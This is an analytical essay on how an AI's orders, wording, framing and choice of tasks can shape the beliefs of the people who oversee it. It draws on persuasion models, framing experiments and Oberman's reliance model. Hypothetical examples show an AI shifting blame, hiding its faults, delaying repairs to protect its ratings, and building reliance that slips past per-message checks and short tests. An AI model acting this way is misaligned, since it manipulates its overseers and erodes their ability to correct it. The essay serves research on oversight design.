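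Independent information also limits the steering. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) replaces the judge with a depositor who is deciding whether to withdraw his money from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A regulator wants him to stay. Withdrawing earns him nothing, while staying costs him 1 if the bank is insolvent and earns him a smaller amount, say 0.9, if it is solvent. With these payoffs, a regulator who controls everything the depositor learns can get him to stay 90% of the time when the bank is insolvent.

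If the depositor has a tip of his own that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula implies that he leaves an insolvent bank at least 43% of the time, even if the regulator knows what the tip was. With a tip that is right 82.5% of the time, this minimum is about 67%. Similarly, an overseer who can inspect the equipment herself is harder to steer than one who has only the AI's messages.

### When the AI wants a particular answer

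Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply the prosecutor's problem to an AI that advises a person on many questions at once. The world is a string of n bits. The AI sees the string, while the person knows only how likely each possible string is. The person guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each guess of 1, whether or not it is correct. As in the original model, the AI commits to a policy that the person knows. The prosecutor's problem is the one-bit version, where 1 means guilt.

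The main result is that when the AI maximizes its own score, the person's expected score is at most halfway between her expected score without the AI and a perfect score of n. Anyone who knows how likely each string is can expect to get at least half the bits right unaided, so the AI's advice can multiply her expected score by at most 1.5.

The proof begins with a conflict between the two scores. A guess of 1 is correct only if the bit is 1, so beyond a certain total, the person loses a point for every extra point the AI gains. The paper then constructs a policy the AI can always use. The AI draws a second string at random, with the same probabilities as the real one, and shows the person both without telling her which is real. If they differ, each is equally likely to be the real one, so she can guess 1 wherever either string has a 1 without lowering her expected score. This guarantees the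 AI a certain number of points, so an AI that does as well as it can must score at least that many, and the conflict between the scores then limits how many she can get.

If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit as a separate trial and exaggerate each one up to her threshold. She does better when the bits are correlated. In a six-bit example, she would get 3.1 bits right on average without the AI and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but the paper does not determine where.

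The setting is artificial, and the ceiling applies to how much a person benefits from advice rather than how much her beliefs change. But the independent case helps clarify the correlation argument. In that case, the AI's messages can depend on the facts and change both the person's beliefs and her guesses without improving her score, just as the prosecutor's did for the judge. So an order has to be informative to be useful because of what the AI knows, but that isn't enough to make it useful to the person who receives it.

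### Merging the technician's orders

The least a technician can learn from an order depends on what she has to do, so a designer who wants her to learn less can change her tasks. The simplest way is to give the same order for any of several faults and have her do all the corresponding jobs each time. This works only if she cannot tell which job was needed.

Suppose the AI always sends "Replace the sensor and restore the setting" when either has gone wrong. She receives this order after half of all faults. Her posterior probability that the AI was at fault is then 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so she has one full bit of uncertainty. The pump and filter orders leave her with no uncertainty. Her average uncertainty is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the orders carry 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the AI's fault. She does an average of 1.5 jobs per fault, because half of the faults lead to two jobs and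 the rest to one.

| Orders | Jobs per fault | Bits about whether the AI was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate orders | 1 | 0.811 |
| Sensor and setting together | 1.5 | 0.311 |
| Filter, sensor and setting together | 2.5 | 0.123 |
| All four together | 4 | 0 |

The first extra half a job per fault removes 0.5 bits, more than half of what she would have learned about the AI. Each further reduction takes more work. In the last row, she does every job after every fault, so a buzzer that signals faults could replace the AI.

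The second row also shows that merging orders can change what an overseer does. If the technician reports the AI to her manager whenever she is more than half sure that it was at fault, she reports it after a quarter of all faults under the separate orders. When one order covers both the sensor and the setting, she is never more than half sure, so she never reports it, even though her average opinion of the AI is the same. A designer might merge the orders only to keep them from influencing her, but doing so would end the reports.

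Letting the AI randomise takes much less work and still reveals nothing about whether it was at fault. *Private Private Information* (2021) studies recommendations that give a person as much information as possible about the state of the world while remaining independent of a signal the designer wants to protect. Here, that signal is whether the AI was at fault. The AI can add "and restore the setting" to every pump, filter and sensor order. When the setting is the problem, the AI picks one of those three combined orders at random, with equal chances.

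Each combined order now has a one-third chance of being sent, whether or not the AI was at fault. Her probability that the AI was at fault therefore stays at 0.25 after any order, yet she can fix whatever went wrong by doing the two jobs in the order. The orders still carry 1.189 bits about the cause, which is the part of the original 2 bits that did not concern the AI. Four separate orders could not convey that part alone. Two jobs is also the minimum, because an order that leaves her unsure whether the setting was wrong has to cover both possibilities.

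This is a counterexample to the oversight version of the inseparability claim. The orders are useful and depend on facts the technician lacks, but even though she knows the policy, she can't learn from them whether the AI was to blame. The policy adds one job per fault, which may be a small burden if restoring a setting takes a minute. It also leaves her unable to tell when the AI has made a mistake.

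The result is fragile. If the control panel shows her that the setting was wrong when she goes to restore it, she learns all 0.811 bits. The result also requires the AI to choose the unnecessary job at random. Cleaning a filter is cheaper than replacing a pump, so an AI trying to save money would send her to the filter every time its own setting was wrong. She would then hear "Clean the filter and restore the setting" after half of all faults, her posterior probability that the AI was at fault would be 0.5 after hearing it, and the orders would again carry 0.311 bits about whether the AI was at fault.

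## What wording and choice of task reveal about the sender

The calculations so far considered only which of the technician's four orders followed which fault, so the orders could have been four coloured lights. Real orders come in words, and the AI could usually have worded an order differently and still got the same pump replaced. It could also have sent someone else, or told her only that the room was hot and let her decide what to do. So she can ask why it chose this wording and why it chose her. Her answers will be beliefs about the AI, which are the beliefs an overseer relies on.

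### What a request takes for granted

The philosopher John Searle set out conditions for a sincere request. The speaker wants the hearer to do something and believes that she can do it, and it isn't obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway. An order also requires the speaker to have authority over her. Searle used these conditions to explain what makes an utterance a request, but a hearer can also use them to infer what the speaker thinks of her. If the technician takes "Replace the pump" as sincere, she can conclude that the AI considers her able to replace a pump and didn't count on her doing so unprompted. The second conclusion may be why people resent being told to do what they were about to do.

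Some of these inferences hold even if the AI has no wants or beliefs. If it sends pump jobs only to people with a record of good pump repairs, being sent one is evidence that the technician has such a record.

The wording of an order can reveal more about what the sender believes. "Isolate the compromised server" can't be true or false, but anyone who reads it learns that a server is compromised. Linguists call this a presupposition, meaning something a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and check whether the assumption remains. "Don't isolate the compromised server" and "Have you isolated the compromised server?" both still convey that a server is compromised. An operator who doubts this can't express her doubt by refusing the order, so she has to ask why the AI thinks so. If she doesn't object, the conversation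 continues as if she had accepted the claim.

The to-do list account of imperatives gives only limited support to the view that an AI can instruct a person without also changing her beliefs. Even if "isolate" in "isolate the compromised server" only adds an item to the operator's list, "the compromised server" still implies that the server has been compromised. An order that identified the server by its number would not make that claim, though the operator might well guess it.

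Presuppositions can also shift blame. Suppose the AI chose the wrong setting and tells the technician to "restore the setting that the night shift changed." Following the order cools the room, but the AI has also blamed the night shift for its own mistake. Because the order contains no assertion, a filter that checked only the AI's assertions for truth would miss the false blame.

Speakers can reveal information without meaning to. Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) note in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* that speakers' descriptions sometimes refer to information that only the speaker has, which reveals it. If a technician can see only one pump and is told "Check the smaller pump," she learns that there is another.

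### Two true descriptions of one fact

A writer who avoids loaded phrases still has to choose among neutral ones. For example, an AI telling the technician to use a new restart procedure could say that the procedure worked in three of its last four tests, or that it failed in one of them. Each statement is true exactly when the other is. Psychologists call such descriptions frames, and when people respond differently to equivalent frames, they call it a framing effect. The traditional view is that framing effects are irrational.

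Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that logically equivalent frames can still provide different evidence. Their argument requires only that a speaker be more likely to choose one frame when some relevant background fact is true. In the technician's case, suppose that fact is that the new procedure works better than the old one, with a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the AI talks about successes 80% of the time if the new procedure is better and 40% if it isn't.

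| What the AI adds | Chance that it says this and the procedure is better | Chance that it says this and the procedure isn't better | Her posterior that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It worked in three of four tests" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| "It failed in one of four tests" | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The choice of frame gives about 0.12 bits of information about whether the new procedure is better, beyond the test result stated in both frames. This is an example of information leakage, which is what a person can infer from how someone chose or worded a message, beyond its literal content. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference that matters to the decision.

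A rational person can respond differently to two logically equivalent statements, because the speaker's choice between them can itself be informative. Sher and McKenzie accept that whatever follows from one statement also follows from the other, but they point out that people would have to treat the two alike only if an experimenter could put the bare fact into someone's head. In practice, a participant learns the fact from a speaker, and the fact that the speaker said one statement is not equivalent to the fact that the speaker said the other. An influence-blind design faces the same obstacle, since the technician can't receive the content of an instruction without also seeing how the AI chose to word it.

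People seem to choose frames that reflect what they know or think about the thing they are describing. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, describe an experiment with a four-ounce container filled to the two-ounce line. Speakers were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started out full than if it had started out empty, and listeners made the matching guess about how it had started. A frame can also reveal an attitude, as when speakers were more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate if the team was obviously inept.

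*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such guesses are enough to produce a framing effect. In the study, 414 students in San Diego imagined choosing players for a college basketball team. Some read that a player had made 40% of his shots and others that he had missed 60%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated his value at 4.93 on average and the second at 3.42.

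A second set of students read the same descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" estimated 42%, and those who read "missed" estimated 49%. So the same player looked further below the norm to people who read about his misses.

Each student in a third set received one of these estimates as a background fact and read about the player in both wordings at once, so nobody in this set saw a slanted description. Students whose estimate came from someone who had read "made" still rated the player higher (5.50) than those whose estimate came from someone who had read "missed" (4.46). The earlier readers' inference had changed these ratings even though it was passed on only as a number. This gap was about two thirds as large as the one the wording produced directly, and the two effects did not differ significantly. The weakest evidence is the difference between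 42% and 49%, which only just reached statistical significance and fell short when the researchers put back eight students they had excluded for repeating the player's own figure.

If people use a frame to guess what is typical, those who already know what is typical should respond to it less. Leong and colleagues tested this with 364 online participants, many of them basketball fans, who took a six-question quiz on the professional league. Their statistical model predicts that people with no correct answers would rate a player who "made 60%" of his free throws 2.27 points higher than one who "missed 40%," compared with only 0.56 points higher for people with a perfect score. On a medical question, describing a treatment by how many patients survive raised its rating by about 2.4 points regardless of basketball quiz score. In an unplanned analysis, however, the expected pattern appeared only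 among women, while men showed no framing effect at any score.

A technician with twenty years' experience of pumps will learn little about pumps from the AI's choice of words, but she probably knows much less about the AI. If it tells her that it got nine of its last ten diagnoses right, she may not know whether that is good for such a system, so the wording can affect her view of the AI more than her view of pumps.

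McKenzie and colleagues think people are usually right to respond to such cues. They compare framing to a visual illusion in which two tabletops drawn the same size look different because the drawing suggests depth. A man who lost his sight at age 3 and regained it forty years later saw the tabletops as equal because his visual system struggled to interpret depth. By the same reasoning, an overseer who ignored wording altogether would be discarding evidence.

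But this evidence is reliable only if the technician is right about the AI's habits. If the AI always talks about successes while she assumes the 80% and 40% in the table, she will conclude every time that the new procedure has a 0.67 probability of being better, although it is better only half the time and every sentence she reads is true. Training on ratings could plausibly give an AI this habit without any developer intending it. The strongest version of the inseparability claim requires a choice between acceptable instructions, and ordinary language provides one for almost any job.

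A developer might respond by telling workers that the wording means nothing. Leong's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, found that framing effects remained in hypothetical stories even when participants read that the speaker's choice of frame was uninformative. Participants did stop responding systematically to frames in a repeated two-player game in which Leong changed the incentives. So experience with a sender may correct a mistaken inference that a disclaimer doesn't. This may help a technician who works with the same AI every week more than someone who takes a single job from it.

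### Why the options look the way they do

An AI that assigns work also decides how to present the choices. It might send a technician a work order with one repair already ticked as the default, which takes effect unless she changes it.

McKenzie and colleagues summarise experiments on defaults that McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein published in 2006. In one, participants learned that policymakers had made either "organ donor" or "not an organ donor" the default. Those told that the default was "organ donor" were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. In another experiment, participants imagined setting the policy. Those who were willing to donate, or thought that people ought to, were much more likely to make donation the default. So, at least in this setting, people who took the default as a recommendation were right.

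Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, extend the idea to any arrangement of options. They argue that people often ask themselves why the designer of a choice presented it as they did. In one field study, about a third of the employees who stayed with their company's default retirement plan said they did so because they thought the company recommended it. In experiments on charitable giving, a low reference amount reduced donations more when the charity seemed to be suggesting it than when people learned that it had been picked at random.

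Two studies of retirement saving show how easily a designer can send the wrong message. Thaler and Benartzi offered employees the chance to commit part of their future pay rises to saving, but only after they had turned down a plan that would start at once, and savings rose. When Beshears and colleagues offered saving now and saving later side by side, savings fell. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that employees took the side-by-side offer as a sign that their employer didn't think saving was urgent, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported this.

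In the earlier example, an AI delayed the order "restore the setting" from Friday to Monday to protect its Friday rating. It could get a similar result less conspicuously by sending the order on Friday with the words "today or Monday". The technician would probably infer that the fault was minor and choose Monday herself. She would then have no grounds to complain about the delay, because she had chosen it.

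Krijnen and colleagues propose that people are especially likely to reason about the designer when they are unsure what they want, when they distrust the designer, when the decision matters to them, when the arrangement has changed, or when the designer has openly said that the arrangement is meant to influence them. The list draws on earlier research, and some of it is conjecture. If it is roughly right, an overseer will read more into an AI's instructions than an ordinary worker does, because her job is to be suspicious and her decisions matter. A designer who tested instructions only on workers in a hurry would underestimate how much those instructions reveal to an overseer.

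Telling people about a default doesn't reliably weaken its effect. Krijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which defaults worked just as well when the designers told people what effect defaults usually have. An overseer can therefore know that someone is steering her and still choose what the designer wanted.

### Direction, pay and surveillance as messages

Suzuki works out when an order reveals distrust of a worker's ability. In his model, a supervisor knows which method suits the job. The worker may know it too, and the supervisor has a private estimate of the chance that he does. She can send any message without penalty. The worker then chooses a method and how hard to work, and effort is more unpleasant for him if he thinks she doubts his ability.

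The supervisor always wants the worker to feel trusted, so saying "I trust you" doesn't prove that she trusts him. Suzuki shows that the supervisor can convey trust credibly only by being less clear about what to do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that clear directions lead to 10 units of output. If she says only "I trust you," a worker who knows the method produces 12 units, because he is more motivated, while one who doesn't know it plays it safe and produces 2. If p is her estimate of the chance that he knows the method, the vague message gives her 12p + 2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 10 only if p is above 0.8. A supervisor with less confidence than that gives directions. The worker understands this, so he infers that she rates him highly if her message is vague, but not if she gives clear directions.

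The model also has an equilibrium in which every supervisor gives clear directions whatever she thinks of the worker. Her directions then reveal nothing about her opinion, because they don't depend on it. The same would be true of an AI that gave full instructions to novices and veterans alike, but an AI that adapted the detail to each person would reveal its estimate of that person.

Suzuki doubts that the neutral convention would last. A supervisor could break it by saying that she had no suggestions because she trusted the worker, and under some conditions he would have good reason to believe her. An AI under pressure to earn good ratings might do something similar, pleasing a confident technician by leaving out help that she turned out to need. Suzuki's result depends on the assumption that the worker cares what the supervisor thinks of him, which may be much less true when the supervisor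 is software.

Pay can also affect what people believe about a task. Suzuki cites a 2003 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole of how to design incentives when a higher reward could damage a worker's own motivation. This can happen, for instance, when people take the reward as a sign of what the person offering it thinks of the task. Krijnen and colleagues give the example of two Swiss communities whose residents became less willing to accept a nuclear waste facility when offered compensation, presumably because they inferred from the offer that living near one was worse than they had thought. Similarly, someone who sees an AI offering ten times the usual rate to count pigeons may wonder whether something is wrong with the job.

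Payments of the same size can reveal different attitudes, depending on how they are presented. In another study that Krijnen and colleagues describe, a company either charged overweight employees more for health insurance or gave the others a discount. The financial consequences were the same, but participants inferred that the company had a low opinion of its overweight employees only when it imposed the surcharge. A designer who fixed the size of every bonus would therefore still have to choose how to present it.

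Watching people work may have a similar effect. Suzuki mentions a 1993 experiment in which Enzle and Anderson found that surveillance could reduce people's own interest in a task, especially when they took it as a sign of distrust. If the AI asks the technician for a photograph of every finished repair, it may need the pictures to diagnose the next fault, but she may still conclude that it suspects her of cutting corners. Explaining what the photographs are for might do more to prevent this than any change to the order.

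### Noticing a view and adopting it

A technician can work out that the AI thinks a repair is urgent without coming to think so herself. Much of the evidence on framing doesn't separate these two steps, because it measures only the final judgment. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tried to separate them in two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,593 participants.

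In their first experiment, researchers gave 597 American adults a report on girls' and boys' equal achievement in mathematics. Half read sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math," which states that the two groups are equal but treats boys as the standard. The other half read the report with girls and boys swapped. Everyone then had to say which group was naturally more skilled, and afterwards copied out whatever in the report had influenced them most.

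| Did the participant cite the comparison as an influence? | Chose boys after "girls are as good as boys" | Chose boys after "boys are as good as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| No (29% of participants) | 77% | 35% |
| Yes (71% of participants) | 51% | 29% |

Word order moved the first group by 42 percentage points and the second by 22. The researchers also tested how well each participant could infer a speaker's view from this kind of sentence, using a fictional journalist writing about two invented groups. People who chose the group the report treated as the standard got 80% of these questions right, and the others got 70%. So those who were better at inferring the view were also somewhat more likely to adopt it.

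Noticing the influence helped people resist it only when they had a reason to. When the sentences compared groups with no reputation for mathematics, such as Montanans and Wyomingites, participants who cited the sentences as an influence were no less affected than the others. An overseer may have a general suspicion of the AI, but reading "the procedure worked in three of four tests" doesn't remind her of any prejudice she already wants to resist. Leong and colleagues also think that people make most inferences from frames without being aware of them, which would make it hard for her to reject a view she had picked up that way.

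When people notice what a sender wants, they can reject it forcefully. In 2016, the lower house of the Dutch parliament narrowly passed a bill to make organ donation the default. The next month, roughly 40 times as many people registered as non-donors as in earlier months, including some who had previously agreed to donate. Krijnen and colleagues think that many residents saw the change as an attempt at coercion. If so, they understood what the legislators wanted and did the opposite.

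People can also go along with a sender's view without adopting it. In an American trial of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, doctors in the control group received only a training module that taught them nothing new. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing still fell from 24% to 13%. Krijnen and colleagues find it plausible that the doctors knew researchers were watching and wanted to look good. If so, the doctors acted on what they inferred the researchers hoped to see, though their opinions about antibiotics may not have changed. The trial wasn't designed to test this explanation.

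An overseer who notices that the AI favours a repair, or doubts her ability, learns something about the system she is judging. But if she adopts its view because of a phrase or a ticked box, she becomes a weaker check on it.

The senders in these experiments were people, or institutions run by people. There is still little research on what people infer from an AI's instructions or from the tasks it assigns them, so applying the results to AI is partly guesswork. Some of the inferences will probably carry over better than others. The technician will feel distrusted only if she thinks the AI has an opinion of her. But she can learn from a frame as long as the AI's wording varies with the facts, as the wording of a system trained on human writing plausibly does. And even if she regards the AI as a mere machine with no opinions, she will still learn from an order to isolate the compromised server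 that a server is compromised.

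## What carrying out instructions does to the person

So far, the technician's beliefs have changed because of what she worked out from her orders. But carrying out orders could also change her, even if they revealed nothing about the world or the AI. She might come to favour a procedure because she has spent a month defending it to colleagues, or stop checking orders because checking has become a chore. Because neither change depends on the information in any one order, a designer could remove all the information from the AI's instructions and still end up with overseers who judge the AI differently.

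### Two accounts of how acting changes attitudes

Psychologists have long argued about why people come to agree with things they have done. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, inconsistent thoughts such as "I oppose this plan" and "I am helping it along" cause discomfort, which people try to relieve. They can't undo the act, so they often change the attitude. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an onlooker would, and no discomfort is needed. A technician who notices that she keeps using the new restart procedure may conclude that she likes it.

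On either account, an obvious outside reason for the act should weaken the effect. Someone with such a reason has less inconsistency to resolve, and an onlooker would infer less about her views from what she did. In early dissonance experiments the reason was money, and the theory predicted that a large payment for acting against one's views would change those views less than a small one. Later experimenters instead told some participants to do a task and reminded others that they could refuse. They typically reported more attitude change among those reminded that they could refuse.

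If those reports are right, a designer can easily guard against changing a person's beliefs by having the AI give plain orders instead of polite requests. A technician ordered to run a test she considers pointless can tell herself that she had no choice, and still consider it pointless.

### Arguing for higher fees in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim about choice with 4,898 students in 19 countries. Induced compliance means getting people to act against their own attitudes. In most of the 39 laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour.

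The experimenter reminded one group that writing was completely up to them, and simply told a second group to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested topics for future committees instead. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, then rated their agreement with the fee rise on a scale of 1 to 9. Most had also rated their agreement at least a week earlier.

| Task | How free they felt to decline (1–9) | Agreement afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier rating |
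|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the rise, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the rise, with no reminder | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Write about other topics, with a reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The measured difference was 0.03 standard deviations (d = −0.03), opposite to the predicted direction. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had reported a d of 2.40, with ten people in each group.

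Students who argued for the rise agreed with it more than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26 for the final rating and 0.31 for the change). The difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and on average the students who argued for the rise still firmly opposed it. The third group's ratings also went up by 0.47 without any arguing, so only about half of the one-point change seems to come from the essay.

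Critics replied that the students without a reminder had still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that these students felt freer than the equivalent group in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted those results as support for the theory. They also found that most studies of this kind had used only 10 to 25 people per group.

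The critics' point still matters for workplace orders, because a volunteer told to begin an essay is under much less compulsion than an employee who could lose her job. The replication therefore leaves open whether compulsion protects attitudes, but it removes much of the reason to think that changing "please" to "do this" would be enough to protect them.

Neither of the two classic accounts fits the remaining effect well. Students who argued for the rise reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other topics, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. If people changed their attitudes to relieve discomfort, as dissonance theory holds, discomfort should help explain why the groups' attitudes differed. But when Vaidis and colleagues controlled for discomfort, the difference grew, and the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the rise.

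A third possibility is self-persuasion. The students had spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and may have found some of them convincing. If so, the effect depends on the task. Replacing a pump doesn't require the technician to think of arguments for replacing it, so most physical work might not change her attitudes. An instruction to "list the advantages of the new restart procedure for the handover notes" would be more likely to change them, although it contains no false statement and might be useful to the next shift. An AI that wanted her to approve the procedure could give her that instruction instead of telling her to list both advantages and drawbacks.

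### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI systems already help people write, usually by suggesting how a sentence might continue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it.

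The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. At first, the model tended to give in when a participant argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. They wanted to test what a strongly biased assistant could do, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary one.

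*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. The assistant's bias also affected the beliefs people reported in a survey afterwards. The survey took place in the same session, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias in its suggestions. The study was published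 in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the change at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Relative to the length of the scale, that is about twice the effect of the tuition essays, but the comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed.

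Warnings did not prevent these changes in belief. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that participants' attitudes shifted even when they were told about the bias, either before or after they wrote. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied chatbots instructed to treat a user's conduct in a personal matter as justified. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Telling people about a default also often failed to stop it from influencing them.

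It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the act of writing. According to Digital Watch, biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and the researchers said this was because participants were in effect writing the biased views themselves. But Particle.news reports that attitudes changed even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps those people wrote similar things in their own words, or perhaps seeing a suggestion while looking for something to say was enough.

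*Reactive Writers* (2026) favours an explanation based on attention. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those an opinionated assistant had suggested. The suggestions made some ideas seem natural to pursue next. Similarly, the judge in the prosecutor's case assessed the evidence correctly but saw only the tests he had chosen to run. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper's study was not designed to establish causes.

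A suggestion in a text editor conveys much more than "Replace the pump," so these experiments can't show that bare orders change opinions. They are more relevant to what overseers write. Suppose the technician's Friday rating includes a paragraph of comments, and the AI she is rating completes her sentences. She could end up with a better opinion of it than if she had written the comments alone, even if she rejected every sentence she disagreed with. Her employer could avoid this by giving her a text editor without the AI.

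### A model of growing reliance

The writing experiments lasted one session, but the technician receives orders every week. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's messages without independent judgment. Oberman treats it as a quantity that the AI's own messages can change. In each round of his model, the person does what the AI directs with probability ε and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Reliance then changes according to this rule:

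ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here ε(t) is reliance in round t, δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages, for example, have a high η. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the AI, so the same message builds less reliance when reliance is already high.

Suppose the technician follows the AI 20% of the time, 5% of her reliance fades each round (δ = 0.05), and the AI sends a message that closes 10% of the gap to full reliance (η = 0.1). Her reliance becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the AI keeps sending such messages, her reliance settles at η / (η + δ), which is two thirds. If her reliance never faded, it would approach 1.

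### When building reliance pays

To find out whether an AI would have an incentive to build reliance, Oberman supposes that it earns approval in each round and can send one of two kinds of message. The first, an answer, is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. The second, a cultivating message, raises reliance but is slightly less useful, which immediately lowers the AI's approval by an amount c. Approval also rises with reliance at a rate α, because a person who already defers to the AI questions its answers less.

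In his numerical example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message lowers the AI's reward by 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ, which measures how much the AI values the future. A reward one round away counts γ times as much as a reward now, one two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on.

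If γ is 0.95, the later gains are worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.19, so building reliance is worthwhile. If γ is 0.9, they are worth only 0.09, and the AI does better by giving plain answers. In general, building reliance is worthwhile when γ is above c / (αη + c(1 − δ)), which is about 0.909 here. If reliance fades faster, this threshold is higher because the gains shrink sooner.

With γ at 0.95, the AI's best strategy is to cultivate for the first 64 rounds and then give only plain answers. Another cultivating message is worth 0.19 × (1 − ε), and once ε reaches about 0.47, that is no more than the 0.1 the AI loses by sending it. An auditor who arrived in round 65 would find a perfectly helpful AI and a person who followed it almost half the time. An AI that gave more weight to later rounds, with γ at 0.99, would continue cultivating until reliance reached about 0.9.

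Ending the relationship early removes the later gains. Suppose that reliance returns to zero after every session. The most valuable time to cultivate is the first round, and the gain depends on how many rounds remain:

| Length of session | Cost of cultivating in the first round | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |
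| No end | 0.100 | 0.190 |

So the optimal adviser never cultivates in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round ones. The effect is tiny at first, because only the first cultivating message in a 16-round session gains more reward than it loses, and it raises reliance from 0 to just 0.01. The example is mainly useful as a warning that developers could test an AI in short conversations, find no sign of cultivation, and then deploy it with the same rewards in a setting where cultivation increases its total reward.

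The figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. If α were zero, the AI would have no reason to cultivate reliance, no matter how patient it was, which is encouraging for influence-blind design. But reliance can grow without that incentive. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. In the formal model, a plain, helpful answer builds no reliance, so the model doesn't cover this case.

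### Why a check on each message registers nothing

Oberman considers a safeguard that blocks any message that would change a person's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance on the AI. No message could exceed this limit, so the rule would block nothing. Suppose the technician's reliance is 0.3, meaning that she ignores the AI 70% of the time. If the AI orders a repair that she would never have made on her own, the probability that she makes it rises from 0 to 0.3, which is exactly the limit. If her reliance later grows to 0.6, the limit rises with it.

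A fixed limit of 0.4 would catch some of those later orders, but it would miss the messages that built the reliance. If she is already on her way to clean the filter and the AI writes "Good thinking, clean the filter," the message doesn't change what she does that day, but it can make her slightly more willing to follow the next one.

Oberman also describes an AI that only tells people to do what they would have done anyway. They lose nothing in practice, but as their reliance grows, they become less able to resist if the AI starts telling them to do other things.

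His result concerns checks on how much a message changes behaviour. A reviewer could instead look for flattery, and might well have stopped "Good thinking." The reviewer would find it harder to stop the driver's assistant this way, because it gained its influence by giving good directions.

### What caps and resets leave open

Oberman compares two safeguards that don't depend on the content of messages. A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, however long the relationship lasts. For the technician, this might be a rule that she diagnose a certain share of faults before seeing the AI's order. A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds.

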